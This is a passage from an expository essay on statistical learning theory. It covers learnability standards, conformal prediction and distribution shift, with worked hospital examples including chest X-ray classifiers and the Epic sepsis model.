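For any class of finite VC dimension, the fundamental theorem also gives a near-best choice uniformly. Whether an algorithm can find the exact best model depends on how many models there are. Suppose software reduces each X-ray to a brightness, recorded as a fraction between 0 and 1, and each model flags the images above some threshold. This class has a VC dimension of 1. By the same counting argument as for a coin's exact bias, every algorithm has some irrational threshold it never returns. If every fraction occurs with positive probability and the labels follow that threshold exactly, the algorithm's chance of picking the best model is zero at every sample size.

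If the thresholds must be fractions, the rule for Peirce's urn works again. The algorithm goes through a numbered list of models and returns the first one whose training error is within 1/m^(1/4) of the lowest. If a best model exists, the chance of picking one tends to 1 as m grows.

The last case is the class of all classifiers on a countably infinite set of inputs. The counting argument again rules out exactness, and the class's infinite VC dimension rules out a uniform guarantee. Nonuniform learnability fails too, because no sequence of classes H₁, H₂ and so on, each of finite VC dimension, can together contain every classifier. For any such sequence, we can choose disjoint finite sets of inputs, with the nth set larger than the VC dimension of Hₙ. The nth set then has a labelling that no classifier in Hₙ produces. A classifier that gives each set its missing labelling belongs to none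 of the classes.

Consistency is still achievable. An algorithm can return the majority label for each input it has seen and answer "healthy" for all others. This works because, in any source, finitely many inputs account for nearly all the probability, and enough data will reveal the more likely label of each. The table also lists polynomial curves of all degrees, on points with fractional coordinates, as a class for which nonuniform learnability is the best achievable standard.

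| Class | Exactly best, pointwise | Near-best, PAC | Near-best, nonuniform | Near-best, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All brightness thresholds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Polynomials of all degrees | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| All classifiers, countably infinite inputs | No | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" may be of little practical use. Forty binary features allow about 1.1 trillion different inputs, so the class of all classifiers on them is finite and gets a "yes" in every column. Yet by the no-free-lunch theorem, even 550 billion training cases do not guarantee an expected error less than 25 percentage points above the best classifier's.

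### Does "highest achievable" pick one standard?

Under Lin's principle, inquirers should strive for the highest achievable standard. Picking exactly the best model is a higher standard than coming near it, and a uniform guarantee is higher than a pointwise one, but the principle does not rank pointwise exactness against uniform closeness. Neither implies the other in general. For brightness thresholds, only uniform closeness is achievable. For the class of models that flag finitely many inputs, only pointwise exactness is achievable, because the models can be put in a numbered list but the class's infinite VC dimension rules out uniform closeness. The two standards do not conflict in a finite class, since an algorithm that comes within any given tolerance of the best model must pick a best one once the tolerance is below Δ.

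If different algorithms meet the two standards, the hospital can meet both by training both algorithms on half its data and comparing their models on the other half, which contains n cases. It keeps the exact algorithm's model unless that model's test error exceeds the other's by more than 1/n^(1/4). Hoeffding's inequality then ensures that the chosen model is nearly as good as the other one, uniformly over all sources. In any particular world that has a best model, the exact algorithm eventually finds one with high probability, and the hospital almost always keeps it. Lin's principle could therefore require both standards wherever each is achievable, but it would not determine how much speed the hospital should give up for exactness.

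The choice of class is a bigger problem for the principle. A hospital that can achieve only consistency over all classifiers can get a uniform guarantee by restricting itself to straight lines. It then meets a higher standard, but on an easier problem, and the principle gives no basis for choosing between the two classes.

### The algorithm that memorises

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the majority-label algorithm Memorize, and use it to argue that consistency is too weak to be useful. It is essentially the program that stored hospital A's training images and labelled every other lung healthy. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, they write that Memorize "lacks the aspect of generalization", although it is consistent on every countable set of inputs. It succeeds only once its training data include nearly every input likely to turn up.

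Memorize fails if brightness can take any real value and no single value has positive probability. Training inputs then never recur, so the algorithm labels every new case "healthy", however large the training set. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some nearest-neighbour rules, which label a new case by majority vote among the most similar training cases, are consistent for every source, including these.

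Even these algorithms can learn arbitrarily slowly. For any learning algorithm and any sequence R(n) that tends to zero, there is a source on which some classifier makes no mistakes, but the algorithm's expected error is at least R(n) for infinitely many n. For example, R(n) could be 1/ln(ln n), which is still 0.18 when n is 10¹⁰⁰. Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi give this theorem in their 1996 book, and *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) restates it.

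One can build such a source by dividing the inputs into groups that carry a half, a quarter, an eighth of the probability, and so on, and fixing each input's label with a single coin toss. Each group must be so large that even a huge sample contains few of its members. The algorithm can only guess the labels of the others, so it gets nearly half of that group wrong. If the groups grow fast enough, R(n) is far below this error by the time the sample reaches that size. The same source remains hard at larger and larger sample sizes, whereas the hard source in the no-free-lunch theorem may change with the sample size.

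One reply is that consistency is necessary for justification but not sufficient. Lin calls it a "minimum qualification", and Sterkenburg suggests that it could serve as a "sanity check". Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David answer that it is easy to make any algorithm consistent. On a countable set of inputs, engineers could run any program for the first trillion cases and then switch to Memorize. This is Carnap's objection again, that a long-run standard does not constrain the short run.

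Whether a method meets the minimum requirement of consistency also depends heavily on the class of classifiers it is compared with. ERM with straight lines is consistent relative to the class of lines, but not relative to all classifiers, because the best classifier may be curved. Memorize is consistent relative to all classifiers. Someone with 50,000 pictures of fish would still be wise to use the lines if few pictures repeat and a line separates seabass from other objects reasonably well. Requiring consistency is sensible only after someone has found a reason to care about a particular class.

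### Only three rates of learning

An algorithm might learn quickly on every source without a rate that holds for all sources at once, because how soon its error starts to fall depends on the source. Bousquet and colleagues call this universal learning. They argue that it fits practice better than the PAC model, because a hospital's source stays fixed as it collects more images, whereas the worst case in a PAC bound can be a different source at each sample size.

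*A Theory of Universal Learning* studies the realisable case, in which the class contains models with true error as close to zero as one likes. A learner achieves rate r if its expected error after n training examples is at most C·r(cn), where the constants C and c may depend on the data distribution. The paper proves that, apart from a few trivial classes, the best achievable rate is either exponential (e⁻ⁿ) or linear (1/n), or the class requires arbitrarily slow learning.

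Every finite class of models is learnable at an exponential rate. Suppose one of 1,000 models never errs and the other 999 each err on at least 1% of cases. The chance that any of those 999 fits 2,000 training cases perfectly is at most 1,000 × 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a million. The worst-case error over all data sources falls only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training cases. This is because for each n there is some source on which an imperfect model errs on one case in n, and such a model fits the whole sample about 37% of the time.

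The VC dimension does not determine the rate. Thresholds on the real numbers and on the whole numbers both have a VC dimension of 1, but the best rate is linear for the real numbers and exponential for the whole numbers. The difference shows up in a game where an examiner names one input after another, each time choosing an input for which either label would still fit some model in the class. With real thresholds she can go on forever, whatever labels she receives, by naming ½, then ¼ or ¾, and so on. With whole numbers, if she starts with 100 and is told that it lies above the threshold, only finitely many thresholds remain, so she eventually runs out of inputs.

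Bousquet and colleagues prove that the rate is exponential exactly when the examiner cannot be sure of continuing forever. In a harder version of the game, she names one input in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and so on, and every labelling of each batch must remain open. Learning may be arbitrarily slow if she can continue this version forever, and the rate is linear if she can continue only the easier version forever.

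A class of models can even be learnable at an exponential rate without being PAC learnable. Suppose the inputs come in groups of one, two, three and so on, and each model in the class flags some inputs from a single group. The VC dimension is infinite because the groups have no maximum size. But one flagged example identifies the group, which leaves only finitely many models.

ERM is no longer a safe choice under this standard, because some versions of it learn arbitrarily slowly on some classes that are learnable at an exponential rate. Bousquet and colleagues instead derive their algorithms from winning strategies against the examiner, run them on several batches of data and combine the results.

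A suitable class guarantees a fast rate on every source, which weakens the complaint that pointwise guarantees give no information about speed. But the hospital does not know C and c, so it cannot calculate how many images it needs, whereas with a PAC bound it could. The realisable case also excludes labels as noisy as those in the example where no model could get below 2.1%. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the three-way result to problems with any fixed number of labels, again in the realisable case.

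### Can more data make a model worse?

A consistent algorithm's error can rise and fall as it approaches the best achievable value. In their 1996 book, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi called a learning rule "smart" if its expected error never rises as the sample grows, whatever the source. They conjectured that no universally consistent rule is smart. The nearest-neighbour rule isn't smart, because on some sources it does better with one training case than with two.

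*A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (Pestov, 2021) explains how such setbacks arise. Suppose half of a hospital's images come from a ward where 20% show a collapsed lung, and half from a ward where none do. An algorithm that gives every lung the majority label among three images has an expected error of 12.2%. If it takes a separate vote in each ward, with three images from each, the expected error rises to 13.1%. Dividing the images by ward will help later, but three images from the first ward are too few for a reliable vote.

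Linear regression can also get worse with more data, because its error peaks when there are as many training cases as features. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) notes that for some learners such peaks may make it hopeless to demand improvement at every sample size.

Viering, Mey and Loog proposed a practical remedy in *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019), which is to keep the old model unless a new one does significantly better on validation data. They care mainly about individual learning curves, because a user may get only one chance to collect data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes the resulting learner as monotone with high probability, but reports that it may learn more slowly than the original algorithm.

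Pestov refuted the 1996 conjecture with a rule that takes majority votes within regions of the input space. The rule splits a region only when the sampled labels in it are sufficiently mixed, and it updates only at widely spaced sample sizes. Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues then proved in *Monotone Learning* (2022) that any classification algorithm can be converted into one whose expected error never rises as the sample grows.

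Any procedure that compares an old model with a new one will sometimes switch to a worse one by bad luck. One solution is to add random noise to the predictions and reduce it as the data grow, so that the gain from less noise outweighs the risk of a bad switch. For two labels, reducing the noise would make a model with an error above 50% worse, so the procedure first compares each model with its exact opposite and keeps the one that does better on the data.

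The loss in guaranteed performance is moderate in theory but could be large for a hospital. With m cases, the new algorithm is guaranteed to do about as well as the original did at some sample size between m/30 − 1 and m, plus an error of order √(ln m / m). With 50,000 images, that sample size could be below 1,700. The added error is about 1.5 percentage points times an unspecified constant, while the classifier's total error is 2%.

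Monotonicity, the requirement that expected error never rise, resembles stability, which forbids a birdwatcher to give up a true answer. Both restrict what a learner can do early on. Suppose there is only one possible input, and an algorithm answers "collapsed" after ten cases whatever their labels. If 60% of labels are "collapsed", this is the best answer, with an error of 40%. To keep its expected error from rising, the algorithm must give the same answer after every possible later sample. It will then be wrong forever if only 40% of labels are "collapsed". Like the birdwatcher who answers "no" too soon, it can't be both consistent and monotone.

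But monotonicity constrains the average error over samples, so an individual hospital's model can still get worse after retraining. An algorithm can also be monotone while ignoring new data for arbitrarily long, much as the birdwatcher can meet the stability standard while suspending judgement for a million ravens. Monotonicity also permits learners that only memorise. If 10% of the labels for every input are "collapsed", Memorize errs 10% of the time on inputs it has never seen and 18% on those it has seen once, so its error can rise at first. The conversion by Bousquet and colleagues would remove this rise, but the resulting algorithm would still have learned nothing that distinguishes one unseen input from another.

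## Can a guarantee be attached to a single prediction?

A classifier with a low average error can still be unreliable for an individual patient. Hospital A's classifier was right on 98% of its test images, but on only 60% of those it flagged. Software can give a doctor more specific information than a single label, either a probability for the image or a short list of labels that should include the right one.

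### Calibrated probabilities

Many classifiers give each image x a probability f(x) of showing a collapsed lung. Such a model is calibrated if, among the images to which it gives probability p, a share p really do show one:

P[Y = 1 | f(X) = p] = p for every p that the model reports

Suppose hospital A's classifier reported 60% for its 500 flagged test images and 0% for the other 9,500, which were the actual shares of collapsed lungs in the two groups. The classifier is then calibrated on the test images. A program that reports 3% for every image is also calibrated at hospital A, but it is useless for deciding whom to treat. The two differ in the average squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for a collapsed lung, 0 for a healthy one), which is 0.012 for the classifier and 0.029 for the program.

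Even an informative, calibrated model can give a misleading probability for an individual patient. Suppose 250 of the flagged images came from the emergency department and 250 from other wards, and that 225 of the emergency images and 75 of the others showed a collapsed lung. The 60% is correct across all flagged images, but the rate is 90% in the emergency department and 30% elsewhere. A second model that assigned 90% to the emergency images and 30% to the others would also be calibrated. Two calibrated models can therefore assign the same patient very different probabilities, and calibration alone does not determine which model the doctor should use.

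### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels instead of a probability. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s. It is easiest to follow with more than two labels, so suppose hospital A also has a network that gives each X-ray a probability for each of ten diagnoses, exactly one of which is right. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. If the hospital wants its sets to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, it proceeds as follows:

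1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when diagnosis y seems not to fit image x. A simple choice is 1 minus the network's probability for y.
2. Collect a calibration set of labelled cases that played no part in training, say n = 999, and compute each one's score for its true diagnosis.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the threshold q. Here that is the 900th smallest.
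4. For a new image, list every diagnosis whose score is at most q.

Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.85. The set for a new image then contains every diagnosis that the network gives a probability of at least 15%. If the network gives 55% to pneumonia, 25% to a collapsed lung, 12% to fluid around the lung and the rest to other diagnoses, the set contains pneumonia and collapsed lung. If it gives 97% to pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia.

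The guarantee does not require the network's probabilities to be calibrated or even sensible. A poor network produces high scores for true diagnoses, which raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are pure noise, each set is a random selection of labels, large enough to include the right one as often as required.

### Why the coverage claim holds

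The set contains the true diagnosis exactly when the new case's score for that diagnosis is at most the 900th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score ranks among the lowest 900 of all 1,000 scores. If the 999 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set therefore contains the true diagnosis with probability 900/1,000, or 90%.

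By the same argument, the coverage for a permitted miss rate α is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Tied scores can only raise the coverage. With α = 10% and fewer than nine calibration cases, the required cutoff is past the end of the list of scores, so the hospital has to include all ten diagnoses.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) connects the method to frequentist testing. For each diagnosis, the hospital in effect tests the hypothesis that the new image, paired with that diagnosis, is exchangeable with the calibration cases. The set consists of the diagnoses for which the hospital does not reject this hypothesis at the 10% level.

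The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. Once the hospital has drawn its 999 cases and set the threshold, its coverage of future patients is a fixed number. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that, for i.i.d. cases without ties, this number follows a Beta((1 − α)(n + 1), α(n + 1)) distribution across calibration sets. Here that is Beta(900, 100), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of hospitals would get coverage between 88.1% and 91.8%, and almost half would get less than 90%. With 99 calibration cases, the 95% range would be roughly 83% to 95%.

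A hospital that wants at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence can use the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th. This stronger guarantee requires i.i.d. cases, whereas 90% coverage on average requires only exchangeability. For example, if the 1,000 cases are a fixed archive in shuffled order, they are exchangeable, but the first 999 determine the last one, so the coverage given those 999 is either 0% or 100%.

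The 90% also does not apply to every set that appears on the screen. If no diagnosis reaches 15%, the set is empty and cannot contain the correct one. Empty sets are common when the coverage target is below the model's accuracy. If a two-label classifier is right 98% of the time, the method can reduce coverage to 90% only by giving no label to at least about 8% of images.

### Coverage for groups and for individuals

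Suppose nine-tenths of patients have unscarred lungs, and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of them and for 45% of the other patients. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as promised. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) call this kind of average "marginal coverage" in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. They give the example of a doctor whose predictions are never right for patients under 25 but are right often enough for older patients to make up for it.

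What each patient would like is conditional coverage, which holds at every input:

P[Y ∈ C(X) | X = x] ≥ 1 − α for almost every x

where C(X) is the prediction set. A hospital could meet this condition for every source without looking at any data, by listing all ten diagnoses 90% of the time and none the other 10%. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved a version of a result by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman that nothing much better is possible. If a method has 90% conditional coverage for every i.i.d. source, and any particular image has probability zero, then its sets must contain nine of the ten diagnoses on average. For numerical predictions, the expected length of the interval is infinite.

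Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. It starts with any source, any image x and any diagnosis y. A second source produces exactly the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise behaves like the first. Under the second source, image x always has diagnosis y, so the method must include y in the set for x at least 90% of the time. But a sample of n cases contains the added pair with probability at most nε, so samples from the two sources can hardly ever be told apart. The method must therefore include y at least 90% − nε of the time under the first source too. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, this lower bound becomes 90%, and the same argument applies to every diagnosis.

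The result holds even for easy sources, because a method that protects against a hidden exception at every image must give uninformative sets even when there are no exceptions. There are finitely many digital images, so none has a probability of exactly zero, but any particular X-ray is improbable enough for the argument to hold almost unchanged. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) stresses that the impossibility applies only to conditional guarantees that hold for all sources, and does not affect marginal coverage.

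Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to demand only 90% coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell on one tenth of the patients, the miss rate there would be at most 10%. They proved that no method that works for all sources and all such groups does essentially better in the expected length of its prediction intervals. The trouble is that "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common.

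### Groups chosen in advance

The hospital can guarantee 90% coverage within each group if it defines the groups beforehand and sets a separate threshold for each from that group's own calibration cases. Exchangeable cases remain exchangeable within a group, so the original proof applies there. If 99 of the calibration cases have scarred lungs, the threshold for patients with scarred lungs is the 90th smallest of those 99 scores. Their prediction sets become larger, and their coverage rises from 45% to at least 90%, again on average over calibration sets.

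Groups can also be defined by true diagnosis, which matters for rare conditions. If 3% of patients have a collapsed lung, sets with 90% coverage overall could omit that diagnosis for every patient who has it. The hospital does not know a new patient's diagnosis, but it can compare the score of each candidate diagnosis with the threshold for that diagnosis. Vovk notes that this controls the counterparts of false positives and false negatives separately.

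Both methods work poorly for small groups, because a threshold based on a few dozen cases is unstable and one based on fewer than nine gives no information at the 90% level. If a patient belongs to several groups, the hospital can list every diagnosis that appears in any of those groups' sets, which protects each group but can make the list unnecessarily long. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies how conservative this is, and gives exact guarantees for groups that don't overlap and for losses other than a simple miss.

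Other methods fit one threshold rule to all the groups together. In simulations with four overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) found that two such methods gave accurate coverage in each group and that ordinary split conformal prediction did worse. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more general relaxation, in which coverage must equal its target after the patients are reweighted by a chosen function of their images. Barber and colleagues show that the difficulty of protecting many groups depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, so it rises with the variety of groups the hospital wants to protect.

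All these guarantees still average over a group, and somebody has to decide which patients count as similar.

### What the prior adds

A Bayesian posterior prediction does refer to this patient, but it depends on the prior, especially when there are few similar cases. Suppose the patient has had a rare operation, and the hospital's records contain only four similar patients, none with a collapsed lung. A uniform prior gives this patient a 17% chance of a collapsed lung, while a prior equivalent to 100 earlier cases, three of them with a collapsed lung, gives 2.9%.

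The impossibility proof shows why an assumption like this is unavoidable. The proof relied on a source that treats one image quite differently from all similar ones. A prior can make such exceptions improbable, so the analyst can learn about an image from similar ones, but nothing guarantees that her prior is right. *CBMA* (2025) cites earlier findings that Bayesian prediction sets often miss their stated coverage.

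Using the posterior predictive probability as the conformal score combines the two approaches. Marginal coverage then holds even if the prior and likelihood are wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates report that if both are right, and some technical conditions hold, the sets have the smallest average size of any conformal method with that coverage. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) makes a version of this practical without a separate calibration set, by reweighting posterior samples for each candidate label instead of refitting the model. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) also treats the two approaches as complementary. For the patient with the rare operation, though, the prior still influences which diagnoses are included in the set, and the guarantee covers only how often such sets contain the correct diagnosis across all patients.

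### Conformal prediction as Bayesian quadrature

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, go further and derive the conformal threshold itself from a Bayesian calculation. Bayesian quadrature estimates an integral by putting a prior on the function and updating it on the function's values at a few points. Here the integral is the average loss on new cases:

L = ∫₀¹ K(t) dt

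where K(t) is the loss that a share t of new cases do not exceed. The calibration losses are values of K, but nobody knows at which positions t they lie. If the cases are i.i.d. and the losses continuous, the positions behave like n random points between 0 and 1, whatever the source. They cut the interval into n + 1 pieces with lengths U₁, …, Uₙ₊₁, and every division is equally likely (a Dirichlet distribution).

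Snell and Griffiths then avoid choosing a prior on K by assuming the worst. On each piece, they let the loss be as high as the next observed loss, and on the last piece as high as the maximum possible loss B. This gives an upper bound on L:

L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + Uₙℓ₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁B

where ℓ₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ ℓ₍ₙ₎ are the sorted calibration losses.

For prediction sets, the loss is 1 if the set omits the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise. With the threshold at the 900th of 999 scores, 900 of the losses are 0 and 99 are 1, and B is 1. L⁺ is then the total length of 100 of the 1,000 pieces, which averages 10%. Choosing the smallest threshold for which this average is at most 10% gives ordinary split conformal prediction.

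The full distribution of L⁺ gives a 49% probability that the miss rate exceeds 10%. To bring that probability below 5%, the hospital must move to the 915th score, which the frequentist calculation also gave. Here, though, the 95% is a posterior probability given the hospital's calibration set.

Snell and Griffiths tested the difference on photographs that each contain several objects, using 1,000 calibration pictures and a limit on the average share of objects missed. Conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to such losses, exceeded the limit in 43.76% of trials. This is consistent with its guarantee, which covers only the average over trials. The Bayesian rule at 95% exceeded the limit in 5.11% of trials, and its sets were only about 4% larger. In an artificial problem with just ten calibration cases, conformal risk control exceeded the limit in 20.92% of trials and the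 Bayesian rule in 0.11%. The Bayesian rate is far below the permitted 5%, which shows that the worst-case assumption can make the rule very cautious with so little data.

The claim that the bound is valid for any prior needs qualification. The Dirichlet distribution describes the positions before anyone sees the losses, and the derivation continues to use it afterwards. An analyst who was certain beforehand that the miss rate was 15% would still be certain of it, and L⁺ would not bound her posterior. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) raises a related objection. It argues that conformal prediction is by nature a rule for producing sets, that there is more than one way to turn it into a predictive probability, and that old objections about coherence apply to the result. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes the more practical limit that new cases must be i.i.d. with the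 calibration data.

Snell and Griffiths quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes on an astronaut who wants to know whether his own spacecraft will last, not how long an imaginary population of spacecraft lasts on average. Their posterior concerns the hospital's own calibration set, but it averages the loss over new patients. It would therefore look just as good at a hospital whose prediction sets omit the right diagnosis for more than half of the patients with scarred lungs.

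## What goes wrong when deployment differs from training?

Hospital B's patients do not come from hospital A's source, so none of the guarantees for A's classifier automatically applies to them. How much this matters depends on what differs. The joint distribution of images and labels factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Statisticians name the common kinds of shift after the factor that changes.

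### Three ways a source can change

Under covariate shift, the mix of images P(x) changes, but the chance of each label given the image stays the same. At hospital A, where one in ten patients had scarred lungs, the prediction sets were right for 95% of patients with unscarred lungs and 45% of those with scarred lungs, or 90% on average. If four in ten patients at hospital B have scarred lungs and nothing else differs, the average falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 75%. Covariate shift can also change which model in a class is best, unless some model in the class is right about every kind of image.

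Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays fixed. For example, a condition becomes more or less common, but images of people with it look the same as before, as do images of people without it.

Under concept shift, the same image gets a different label. If radiologists at hospital B report small lung collapses that those at hospital A ignore, P(y | x) differs, and a model that made no errors at A will make some at B. Label shift also changes P(y | x), since a faint line on an X-ray is stronger evidence of a collapsed lung where collapsed lungs are common, but people usually reserve the term "concept shift" for changes in what the labels mean or in what causes them.

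### The same classifier where the condition is rarer

Suppose the only difference between the hospitals is that 0.3% of images at hospital B show a collapsed lung, compared with 3% at A. The classifier still flags every collapsed lung and wrongly flags 200 in every 9,700 images without one.

| Per 10,000 images | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs, all flagged | 300 | 30 |
| False alarms | 200 | 206 |
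| Total error | 2.00% | 2.06% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 60% | 13% |
| Total error of a program that always answers "healthy" | 3.0% | 0.3% |

Someone who monitored only the total error at B would notice almost nothing. A doctor there would find that seven alarms in eight were false, and might start to ignore them. A classifier calibrated at A that reported a 60% probability for each flagged image would be badly overconfident at B. The program that finds nobody now has about a seventh of the classifier's error, so total error is an even worse guide to usefulness at B than at A.

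### Pneumonia detectors in three hospital systems

Real hospitals differ in several ways at once. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on images from all three sources.

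Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC compares images across the two labels, so pure label shift would not change it. The network trained on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 at NIH, and the network trained on NIH images scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, so something besides the frequency of pneumonia must have differed between the sites.

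The network trained on both sources looked much better, with an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two systems, but it scored 0.815 in Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Radiologists had reported signs of pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of those from NIH. Within each hospital, the joint network did about as well as the networks trained there, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. A separate network could tell which of the two systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient helped it do this, but most regions of the image were enough on their own.

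To test whether networks use such clues, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system. In every group 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the two systems varied from group to group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from the same mix | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
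| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Networks that did better on their own mix did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. But the experiment varied little except the imbalance, so it is good evidence that the imbalance caused the gap.

The joint network's alarms show how several shifts combine. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, 28% of its alarms were correct on the mixed test set and 1.3% in Indiana. If only the frequency of pneumonia had changed, about 3% would have been correct. The rest of the drop came from a higher false-alarm rate. The network flagged 29% of cases without pneumonia on the mixed set and 77% in Indiana. The labelling also differed, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's cases from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia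 as present even when a report mentioned it only as a possibility. Some of the apparent failure may therefore be concept shift.

The problem remains even when a network is trained and used in the same hospital. One network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai X-rays came from the emergency department or a ward. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their patients had different rates of pneumonia.

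Zech and colleagues also describe a danger for software like hospital A's. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many NIH images labelled with a collapsed lung also show the tube. A network may learn to find tubes, which are easier to see than the collapse. It would then do well on a held-out test but miss collapsed lungs in new patients in the emergency department, who have no tube yet.

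### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Hospitals across the United States have relied on a model from Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version, released in 2018, estimated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) evaluated it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had claimed at least 0.76 in its information sheet, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

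The model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It therefore flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without, and about 12% of its alarms were correct.

The two AUCs measure slightly different things. One of the researchers, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to patients. The model had learned to predict a different label from the one doctors wanted.

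*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later evaluations of this version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

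In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it prospectively on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of alarms were correct. Those thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have caught far more or far fewer cases than it intended.

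Sepsis affected 4.1% of the patients studied at Michigan and 1.8% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. If this had been the only difference, the share of alarms that were correct would have dropped from 13% at Michigan to about 6% at MetroHealth. It was actually 20%, because the model raised false alarms for only 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis, compared with 17% of Michigan's. The calculation for hospital B therefore illustrates the risk from one kind of change, but it is a poor forecast when the patients differ in other ways.

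### Equal test scores, different behaviour in use

A network that relies on chest tubes may be the best possible model for hospital A's images. In other cases, another model would work better at hospital B, but the engineers pick the wrong one because both have the same test error at A. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same error on held-out data.

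They illustrate this with an epidemic. In a standard equation, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person is infectious. Early data determine only this difference. A disease with β = 0.6 and D = 2 grows at 10% a day, and so does one with β = 0.15 and D = 20. The equation implies that about 1.5% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. A forecaster who fits the early data perfectly may predict either peak, depending on where the fitting program started its search.

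Neural networks with nearly the same accuracy on an ordinary test can differ much more on distorted images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The networks that did slightly better on the ordinary test were not detectably better on the pixelated images.

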